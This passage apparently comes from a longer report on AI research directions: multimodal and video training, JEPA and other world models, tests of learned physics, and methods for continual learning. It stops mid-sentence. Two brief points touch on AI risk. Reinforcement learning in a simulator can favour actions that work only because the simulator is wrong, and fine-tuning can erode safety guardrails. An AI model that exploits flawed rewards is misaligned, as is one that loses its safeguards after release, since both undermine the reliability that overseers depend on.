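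This fits the long-standing success of attaching encoders to finished language models. Shukor and colleagues note that such models often need surprisingly little adaptation to work with images, presumably because people have written so much about what things look like and where they are. A model can therefore learn a lot about the visual world from text alone, so training on images adds less.

Pictures can contribute little to a model's score on a visual benchmark. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) examined VQA, a widely used set of questions about photographs. Guessing from the overall frequency of answers gave a loss of 4.83. A model given only the question reached 2.68, and one also given the photograph reached 2.41, so the question alone accounted for 89 percent of the improvement. A better score on such a test may come mostly from better language skills.

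Ma and Narayanan also studied what a model can learn only when it trains on two modalities together. In one experiment, the model had to add a digit shown in an image to a digit spoken in a recording and give the last digit of the sum. Extra images without recordings, or recordings without images, never helped. The model did no better than chance until it had trained on about 2,900 different pairs, with about 40,000 exposures in total. On a harder test that compares two photographs with a sentence, the typical threshold was about 2,550 pairs.

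These were small classifiers with at most 210 million parameters, so the thresholds mean little for frontier models, but the principle is more useful. Silent footage can teach a model how objects move, but not what people call them or which instructions go with which actions. A narrated repair video can teach all of this, so an hour of it may be worth much more than an hour of security camera footage.

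### Zero-shot tests of video models

A model trained mainly to generate video might learn to reason in pictures instead of words. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with Veo 3, Google's video generator. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and judged whether the eight-second video it produced contained the solution. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the model received no training for the particular task. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged informally and 7 that they measured.

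Veo 3 could outline objects, simulate floating and burning, and move a red dot through a maze. They call this last kind of behaviour "chain-of-frames", by analogy with the written steps of a reasoning model. The measured results were uneven:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges in photographs, best of 10 | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Separating objects in simple photographs, best of 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
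| Solving 5 × 5 mazes, best of 10 | 78 percent | 14 percent for Veo 2 |
| Completing analogies that involve rotation or reflection | below chance | 33 percent by guessing |

The maze result shows fast progress, since Google released the two versions only about three months apart. But a maze counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of 14 percent per attempt would be enough to reach 78 percent. Repeated attempts are useful for mazes because a computer can check each one and discard the failures, but a household robot carrying a glass can't make ten attempts and keep the best.

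Wiedemer and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Google's service passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it, and they think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the maze, symmetry and robot-navigation tasks from the image alone, which makes the same explanation less likely for those tasks. Wording also mattered. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the best and worst prompts produced success rates 64 percentage points apart.

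Veo 3's scores depend on how the prompt is worded. "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" treats this as a reason to think that the scores understate the model's ability, since a better prompt might reveal more. That is reasonable for a single task, and early language models were also sensitive to prompts. But a user still needs to know in advance which prompt will work, and Veo 3 failed at some everyday problems, such as planning how to move a sofa through a small door and showing how to fold laundry.

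Gemini 2.5 Pro solved small mazes more often than Veo 3 when it received them as text, but it fell behind Veo 3 on 9 × 9 mazes and generally struggled when it received a maze as an image. Generating a path frame by frame seems to have an advantage on larger spatial problems. This doesn't show that training a language model on video would improve its reasoning in words.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) introduced MME-CoF, a benchmark for chain-of-frames reasoning, which researchers had rarely explored. It also describes a study that applied the zero-shot method to medical scans, where video models traced organs and predicted later images in a sequence. The medical results add more to the evidence for visual skills than for reasoning, because tracing an organ doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps.

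### From video to physical tasks

Video shows the fine detail of how a scene changes when a camera or a hand moves, which text descriptions of movement leave out. Learning this detail is therefore the most plausible advantage of multimodal training. Researchers are also seeking it with more specialised designs called world models, such as interactive simulators and Meta's JEPA models, which predict abstract features of a scene.

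Tong and colleagues tested whether a general multimodal model could plan a route. They trained it to predict a robot's next camera view from four earlier frames and a movement written as numbers in ordinary text. To plan, a separate program proposed 120 sequences of eight movements at a time, used the model to predict where each would lead, and kept improving the ones whose final predicted view looked most like a picture of the goal.

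General video was more useful than extra robot data. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video planned more accurate routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In another test with 200 billion training tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens, brought hardly any improvement. Robot data are slow and expensive to collect, so a method that needs so little of them could make new physical skills much cheaper to develop.

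But navigation is a fairly easy physical task. It involves little contact with objects, and a robot that drifts off course can usually correct itself. Grasping a cup also depends on weight, friction and touch, which ordinary video doesn't record, so a generated video can look right even if the forces it implies would crush the cup. Wiedemer's team generated convincing videos of hands manipulating objects but did not test any real robots.

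### Which benefit would change the course of progress?

Relieving the text shortage would have the largest effect, because developers could keep scaling language models as they do now, but the evidence that it would work is the weakest. Transcripts might delay the shortage by a few months, while training on unlabelled video has so far produced almost no improvement on text. A much larger model might learn more from video, as Aghajanyan's formula would allow, but the later studies show no trend in that direction.

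Better reasoning in text would also matter a great deal, since it would improve the systems people already use. The measured effects on text are small, and they are positive for some architectures and negative for others, so forecasters have no good reason to predict faster progress because of them. A convincing test would hold the text and the model design fixed, add video at frontier scale, and compare performance on new reasoning problems as well as prediction error.

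The case for physical tasks is the strongest of the three, although the evidence still comes from small models and simulated plans. Success at physical tasks would widen the range of work that AI systems can do, but it wouldn't necessarily make them improve faster at mathematics or programming. It would also create demand for records of what happened after a machine pushed, lifted or dropped something, which the internet lacks.

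## World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. A robot with a good one could compare several ways of reaching for a cup before moving its arm. Researchers disagree about what such a model should produce. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says it should let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). His kind of model doesn't need to generate images. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, wants a model that learns how space looks and behaves and can generate images of it, including a view of a garden from an angle no camera has captured.

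LeCun also makes the best-known case that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July 2026.

### LeCun's argument against language models

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are "becoming really good at generating code", but that this won't lead to human-level intelligence. Some of his reasons have held up better than others.

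He argues that a language model only predicts the most likely next word, so it imitates the form of language without knowing any facts. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't follow that the model knows no facts. To predict the last line of a proof, a model has to represent something about the earlier steps. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* makes a similar point about the complex representations inside frontier models. Models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely words. By 2026 the best models had time horizons of around 16 hours on METR's software tasks, which is hard to explain as imitation of phrasing.

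In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate in autoregressive text. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability:

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being a fatal error, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Reasoning models do much better than this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent of AIME problems. If its answers had all been 10,000 tokens long, the formula would imply only one fatal error in every 40,000 tokens. More likely, most errors aren't fatal, because the model learned to check its work and try again.

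*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out another safeguard for text. A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, which removes small deviations at every step. Errors in continuous quantities, such as positions, can grow without limit, so the problem LeCun identified may be worse for world models than for language models.

LeCun's claim that intelligence starts with action in the physical world is more persuasive. Transformer's article contrasts the 50 supervised hours a learner driver needs in Florida with the 200 million miles Waymo's driving system has covered, which would take 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour. The comparison leaves out the roughly 15 years the learner has already spent watching and moving things, but LeCun thinks machines lack that early experience. This helps explain why AI is weaker at physical tasks. It doesn't show that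 a model trained on text must stall in mathematics or programming, and progress in both fields up to 2026 counts against such a limit.

He is also right that language models lack persistent memory, since their weights stay frozen after training, but his own robot system has the same limitation.

Finally, advocates of world models think that language models plan badly because they lack a good model of cause and effect. Language models do still struggle with long projects, as their low scores on the Remote Labor Index show. But poor judgement or lost details could also cause these failures, so the scores don't point to a missing world model in particular. Even if all of LeCun's criticisms were right, his alternative would need evidence of its own.

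### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. When a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day, a robot only needs to know where the ball will go. A model that predicts pixels also has to account for every leaf, though nobody can predict how each one will move. A JEPA model instead predicts a representation of the scene, a set of vectors that can omit the leaves.

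The version for video works as follows:

1. A program hides some patches of a video clip y, which leaves an incomplete clip x.
2. An encoder, E_θ, turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A predictor, P_φ, receives these vectors and markers Δ_y for the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts the vectors that belong there.
4. A second encoder, E_θ̄, processes the complete clip and supplies the correct vectors.

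The loss, summed over the hidden patches, is:

L = ‖P_φ(Δ_y, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of vectors. Training could bring the loss to zero by making the encoders produce the same vector for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the vectors would contain no information. Researchers call this representation collapse.

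Two measures discourage it. The term sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training can't lower the loss by adjusting the targets directly. The second encoder's weights are also a slow average of the first encoder's:

θ̄ ← m·θ̄ + (1 − m)·θ

If m were 0.999, each step would move the second encoder only 0.1 percent of the way towards the first. These measures work in practice, but outputting the same vector for every input would still give a perfect score, so the loss alone doesn't prevent collapse.

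*LeJEPA* (2025) replaces them with an explicit penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that spreads equally in all directions. Vectors that all sit at one point therefore receive a large penalty. The paper includes a proof that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. It also includes tests on more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

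*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) disputes the theory. It found that trained LeJEPA models don't reach this distribution, because another part of the loss makes a vector's length depend on its direction. The paper's looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs, with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Collapse therefore looks like a manageable engineering problem, though researchers still disagree about how best to prevent it.

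The basic predictor also predicts only one future. If a car at a junction might turn left or right, the model may predict something in between. *Variational JEPA* predicts a range of futures, but its developers have tested it only in theory and toy experiments, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project that included LeCun, is the most detailed test of this approach on real robots. The team first trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, without any information about actions. Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 point, and a larger encoder added 1.5 points. These gains are modest, and they come from too few models to fit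 a scaling law.

The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The recordings included the arm's position but no rewards or task labels. Each action was seven numbers describing changes in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the encoded scene will change after an action.

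To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The planning program then looks for the actions that minimise this quantity:

Energy = ‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the encoded camera image, s is the arm's current state, z_g is the encoded picture of the goal, and a_1 to a_T are the planned actions. In the timed tests, T was 1, so the program planned one action at a time:

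1. The program drew 800 possible actions at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. The world model predicted the result of each action, and the program measured how far that result was from the goal.
3. The program moved the distribution towards the best actions and drew again, for ten rounds in all.
4. The arm carried out the chosen action, which could move its hand by up to about 13 centimetres. The camera took a new picture and the search began again.

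Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that imitates human demonstrations, after training Octo further on the full robot dataset. Each success rate below covers 20 attempts:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Grasp a cup | 65 percent | 15 percent |
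| Grasp a box | 25 percent | 0 percent |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 percent | 15 percent |
| Move while holding a box | 75 percent | 70 percent |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 percent | 15 percent |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 percent | 10 percent |

This is good evidence that a model that has already learned from ordinary video can learn a lot from a little robot data. The exact success rates are less certain. With 20 attempts, a rate of 80 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 58 to 92 percent. Octo is also an old baseline, so the table doesn't show how the method compares with the best robot models of 2026.

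The tasks were short, and people did part of the planning. For picking and placing, a person supplied three pictures: one of the robot holding the object, one of the object near its destination and one of the object in place. The system worked toward the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Each step took 16 seconds of computation, so computation alone took nearly five minutes.

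Without the intermediate pictures, a planner that looks one step ahead gets little signal to reach for the cup, because an empty hand beside the cup doesn't look much more like the final picture. It would have to search over long sequences of actions, and their number grows exponentially with length. Camera placement was also a problem, because the robot's base was often out of view, which made directions ambiguous. The team tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

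### JEPA against a video generator

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model, after training it further on the same robot data. In one laboratory, Cosmos reached target positions in 80 percent of trials but never completed the pick-and-place tasks, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80 percent of trials and the box in 50 percent. Planning each action with Cosmos took four minutes, even with only 80 possibilities per round.

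*From Generation to Simulation* describes this as roughly a 15-fold speed advantage for JEPA. But V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many possibilities in each round, so it got through about 150 times as many per second.

It's less clear how much of that advantage comes from predicting representations. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, 23 times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, and generates each result through repeated denoising. V-JEPA 2-AC's representation is also larger than the picture, since it turns a frame of 256 × 256 pixels, which contains 196,608 numbers, into 360,448 numbers. A fairer test would compare models of similar size with the same time to plan.

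### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, based in Paris, to develop these ideas. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research and not have a product within months.

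LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no research results of its own at the time. LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model for images and language, in December 2025. It reportedly matched the best vision-language models of similar size on visual tasks with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. In September 2026, AMI's Michael Rabbat still described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

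Other research on JEPA has addressed some of V-JEPA 2's limitations. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels instead of freezing the encoder first. *H-JEPA* (2026) learns a hierarchy of world models for visual planning, which could let a robot choose its own intermediate goals and then plan the short movements between them. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the architecture to driving and cites work that updates the world model during planning.

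### Worlds that people can see

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a text description and updates it as a user moves around. Marble, from World Labs, produces three-dimensional scenes for uses such as games and visual effects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a successor to the model behind Marble. Atlas takes in text, images, video and 3D data, generates up to a minute of video at 1440p, and can rebuild a real place from photographs for robot simulation. World Labs says the model improves with more training compute, as language models do.

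Generating the whole scene takes more computation, but people can check the result by looking at it, and other AI systems can practise in it. The picture can still mislead people about what the model has learned. In older work on control, an agent and its world model learned together, so the model had to predict what the agent's actions would do, whereas a video generator usually has no agent. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a generator shows an apple falling, it may have captured the dynamics of the scene or may simply have followed the prompt.

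### Training inside a simulator

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned in a generated world. Its developers trained a world model with 2 billion parameters on recordings of the video game Minecraft. They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent inside the model's predictions, without letting it practise in the real game.

The test was to obtain diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires a long series of tools. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do this without playing the game during training, though it reached diamonds in only a small share of its attempts. It did much better overall than an earlier OpenAI agent, with 100 times less data. Practice inside the model also worked better than only imitating the recordings.

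Its predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), needed no human recordings but took 100 million steps of live play. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, that is about 4,000 games of 20 minutes each. A developer can easily run that many games on a computer, but training a robot would be expensive if it broke a cup in each of its first thousand attempts.

A learned simulator has to feed its own predictions back in as input, and small errors can grow. A simple model of this, starting with no error, is:

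e_(t+1) = λ·e_t + δ

The new error made at each step is δ, and λ says whether the system shrinks or magnifies the errors already present. The table gives the total as a multiple of δ:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl resembles the first row, since a small error in its position soon stops mattering, while colliding billiard balls resemble the last. Training an agent in the simulator can make the problem worse, because reinforcement learning favours any action that earns a reward there, including one that works only because the simulator is wrong.

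Developers can limit these errors in several ways. Liu and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, which taught their model to recover from imperfect predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC learned partly from two-step predictions, and its planner replaced the predicted scene with a new camera image after each action. A new image removes accumulated error, but it can't help an agent judge the distant results of a choice it hasn't made yet.

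### Do these models learn physical laws?

A simulator that has learned the laws of motion should work in new situations, while one that has learned only what motion usually looks like may fail. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using simple two-dimensional videos of moving and colliding balls. They trained video models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on up to 3 million videos.

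For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's velocity error was 0.012 when the speeds and sizes fell within the training range, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times the error within it, and more data and larger models did not reduce it. The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model might make a slow ball reverse direction for no physical reason.

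The models handled new combinations of familiar objects much better. With ten times more training data, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67 to 10 percent. Most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things, so broad training may be enough for many uses even if the model never learns the underlying law.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits accurately had learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square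 of the distance. The formulas they found made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance.

Liu and colleagues traced this failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. By a rough calculation, each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. The model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, but learned this too poorly to work out distances reliably.

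Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training and varied how many earlier positions the model could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did. With only the last two positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Two positions are enough because, over a short interval Δt, Newtonian motion approximately follows:

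r(t + Δt) = 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

Here r is the position and a is the acceleration, which depends on the current distance from the sun. This reply shows that a transformer can learn a physical law from predictions alone. But the researchers already knew that two positions were enough, and someone studying an unfamiliar system might not know what to leave out.

The most encouraging evidence from video is *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used six existing video generators to predict how a hanging lamp swings in an earthquake. Before further training, none produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. The team then trained each one on 5,206 simulated videos, using a loss with no term for physical accuracy.

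Afterwards, all six models reproduced resonance, the large swing that occurs when the shaking matches the lamp's natural rhythm. Five also reproduced a subtler effect, that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing. A real pendulum takes 7.1 percent longer when it starts at 60 degrees than when it starts at 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, so the models had few obvious examples to copy.

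Some models reproduced the law but failed to apply it. When Li and colleagues showed the six models a single picture of the lamp held at 60 degrees, only one made it swing correctly, and only in three of four trials. Four others succeeded after seeing two seconds of correct motion, so the static picture evidently gave them too little information.

These results weaken Kang's conclusion but don't overturn it, because the models learned one kind of motion from thousands of examples. In further tests, they missed brief impacts, such as those of a rocking block. This matters for robots because grasping, dropping and stacking all depend on brief contacts.

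### Robots first, other work later

V-JEPA 2's tests with real robot arms and Tong and colleagues' simulated navigation experiments support the fairly narrow claim that world models can reduce the amount of robot data needed for short tasks. They do not show that household robots are close. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a box in only 25 percent of attempts, even with a camera position that people had chosen by hand. It picked up and placed a box in 65 percent of attempts, but a person had supplied pictures of the intermediate steps.

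The case for using world models in other kinds of work is mostly theoretical. Transformer's article describes the hope that they could simulate causes and effects in business, so that an agent could break a goal such as entering a new market into smaller steps. V-JEPA 2's planner would have to change a lot to do this. It compares its predictions with a picture of the goal and searches over actions made of seven numbers, but a company has no picture of a successful product launch, and its possible actions don't fit into a short list of numbers.

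In programming, a learned simulator also saves little, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and undo the change within seconds. World models have more to offer where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. AMI's partnership with Nabla, a digital health company, may eventually test whether they help with medical decisions.

World models may also be combined with language models, although LeCun opposes relying on language models. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination set records among models with about 8 billion parameters on several tests of answering questions about videos. They also suggest using language to give robots their goals, because asking for a clean table is easier than photographing one in advance.

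## Systems that keep learning from experience

V-JEPA 2 and today's language models don't improve with practice, because their weights are frozen. Researchers who want to change this have two aims. One is continual learning, which means updating a deployed model without erasing its old skills. The other is to train systems mainly by trial and error instead of on human data. A system can do either without the other. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned entirely by trial and error and then stopped learning, while an office assistant could keep learning from its users' documents without ever experimenting.

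### How new training erases old skills

A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights is enough to show it:

y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and training on it gives the weights (1, 0). Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 1). With these weights, the model outputs 1 on task B, so training on task B raises them. Both inputs are 1, so both weights rise equally until they reach (2, 1), which gives the correct output of 3. But the model now outputs 2 on task A instead of 1.

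The weights (1, 2) would solve both tasks. Training missed them because nothing in task B's data penalised a change to w₁. Training would reach (1, 2) if it mixed in examples of task A, a method called replay, or if it froze w₁, which task A depends on, and changed only w₂.

Replay works in large models too, but a system that learns for years would have to retrain on a growing collection of old material. Freezing the right weights is harder in a network with billions of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones an old skill depends on.

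### Changing a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, designed a model that makes this choice easier. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads at most 128. To teach the model something new, their program gives each slot i a score:

score(i) = (slot i's share of the reads in this batch) × log((B + 1)/(B_i + 1))

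B is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text, here 1,000, and B_i is the number of them that read slot i. If every background batch reads a slot, the logarithm is zero and training does not change the slot. If only ten do, the logarithm is 4.5. In the main test, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze the rest of the model.

Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested it on a separate set of questions. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, cut the test score by 89 percent. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, cut it by 71 percent. Sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the advantage came from a simpler optimiser, but the model still forgot less with sparse memory fine-tuning when all three methods used the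 same optimiser.

By a rough calculation, such an update takes up about 1 megabyte (500 slots of 1,024 two-byte numbers), while a separate copy of the whole model would take up 2.6 gigabytes. A company could therefore store personal updates for many users.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing models and again found little forgetting. But both studies taught the models facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in a database is the natural solution today. The method would be more valuable if it also worked for skills such as programming in an unfamiliar style.

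### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets when it learns a new skill depends heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers that somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

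They investigated the reason with a small network that could recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose the network sees a 4. The illustrative figures below compare reinforcement learning with supervised training that happens to use "8" as the label for every even digit:

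| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 60 percent | 84 percent | 1 percent |
| 8 (correct) | 10 percent | 14 percent | 97 percent |
| 9 (wrong) | 30 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.58 | 3.04 |

Both trained networks are right 98 percent of the time, but supervised training moved the answers much further. The last row measures that movement:

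KL = Σ π₀(y)·log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) is the probability afterwards. This quantity explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 percent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also built a set of correct labels that were as close as possible to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to what the model already does, and a developer can get it with either supervised training or reinforcement learning.

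Later work supports the result, with qualifications. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused a negligible loss of instruction-following in models derived from DeepSeek's R1. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. That paper also questions whether KL divergence alone can predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether their rule holds for frontier models.

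Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach a model facts it would almost never guess, such as the name of a customer it has not encountered. Sparse memory updates suit these facts better, so a practical system might need both methods.

Some forgetting may be reversible. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a quick change in a model's outputs from a much slower loss of the internal representations behind them. Until those representations are lost, a different prompt can still bring out a skill that seems to be gone. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that even training on harmless instructions can damage a model's guardrails, and proposes a way to make them last longer. The results of tests done before release may therefore not apply to a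 model that keeps learning afterwards.

### Memory that changes during use

The methods above update a model in separate training sessions. Another group of designs changes some of the weights while the model reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited stretch of text with a small network M that acts as long-term memory. For each token, the model computes a key k_t and a value v_t, measures how badly M recalls the value from the key, and corrects M:

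ℓ = ‖M_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖²

S_t = η_t·S_(t−1) − θ_t·∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t)·M_(t−1) + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token doesn't fit what M has stored, so unexpected material changes the memory most. θ_t sets the size of the correction. S_t carries part of earlier corrections forward, which helps M retain what comes just after an unexpected event. α_t sets how much old content fades. This update closely resembles the delta rule in Kimi K3, except that K3 stores its memory in a single matrix and M can have several layers. In one test, replacing the layered memory with a single matrix lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7 to 85.3 percent.

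The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters. It averaged 52.5 percent on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the best rival hybrid. On the hardest of three tests that required finding a detail in 16,000 tokens of text, it scored 95.2 percent, while Mamba-2 and DeltaNet scored zero. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a paper by other researchers, reports that missing code and unspecified design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

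Test-time training applies the same idea to the language model itself, which keeps adjusting its weights by predicting the next token as it reads the prompt. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) also prepares the model's starting weights so that they adapt well. A 3-billion-parameter model built this way gained as much from longer contexts as a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, over 100,000 times less compute than today's largest runs. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model first pick out the relevant passages to train on, and identifies this choice as a key part of making the method work.

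### Nested Learning and the Hope model

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs memories that change at many speeds. In a transformer, attention responds to every token and the feed-forward layers never change after training, with nothing in between. Their model, Hope, adds a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals; for example, one might update every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. The blocks that update often adapt quickly, while the slower ones keep information longer and can restore some of what the faster ones lose. Hope also adjusts part of its own learning rule as it reads. *VisionHOPE* (2026) extends this design to images and limits the size of the updates to keep them stable.

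In the most relevant experiment, a model read material on two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated phrases from each into English. For this and their other tests of continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues adapted existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. An ordinary model that relied only on its context did far worse after studying both languages in turn than after studying just one. Hope with three extra levels of memory studied both and nearly matched the ordinary model's results for languages studied separately.

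This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only two languages, and a simple program could have helped the ordinary model by loading only the material for the relevant language.

Hope also did well as a general language model. A version trained from scratch with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.0 percent on the standard tests, compared with 53.4 percent for a transformer. But Hope was much worse than a transformer at exact recall. When Behrouz and colleagues hid several keys in 16,000 tokens of text and asked for one entry, Hope found it 14.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for a transformer. A version of Hope that kept full attention scored 60.8 percent, so the new memory seems to work better as an addition to attention than as a replacement.

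None of these experiments shows a model improving over months of work. Hope's fast memories start each new text from the same learned state, so whatever they store is lost when the text ends. An operator could save the changed weights and continue from them, but then each new document could overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, bringing back catastrophic forgetting.

### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

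In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that there is a limit to how far human data can advance AI. They expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. These agents would act over months or years instead of in short conversations, adapt continuously, plan with world models, and get their rewards from measured results in their environment.

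They object that rewards based on human opinion are limited by the judgment of the people who give them. If a person scores an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent earns nothing for a good idea the person fails to recognise. An agent that could carry out the plan and measure the result would not have this problem.

Their main precedent is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and it learned as follows:

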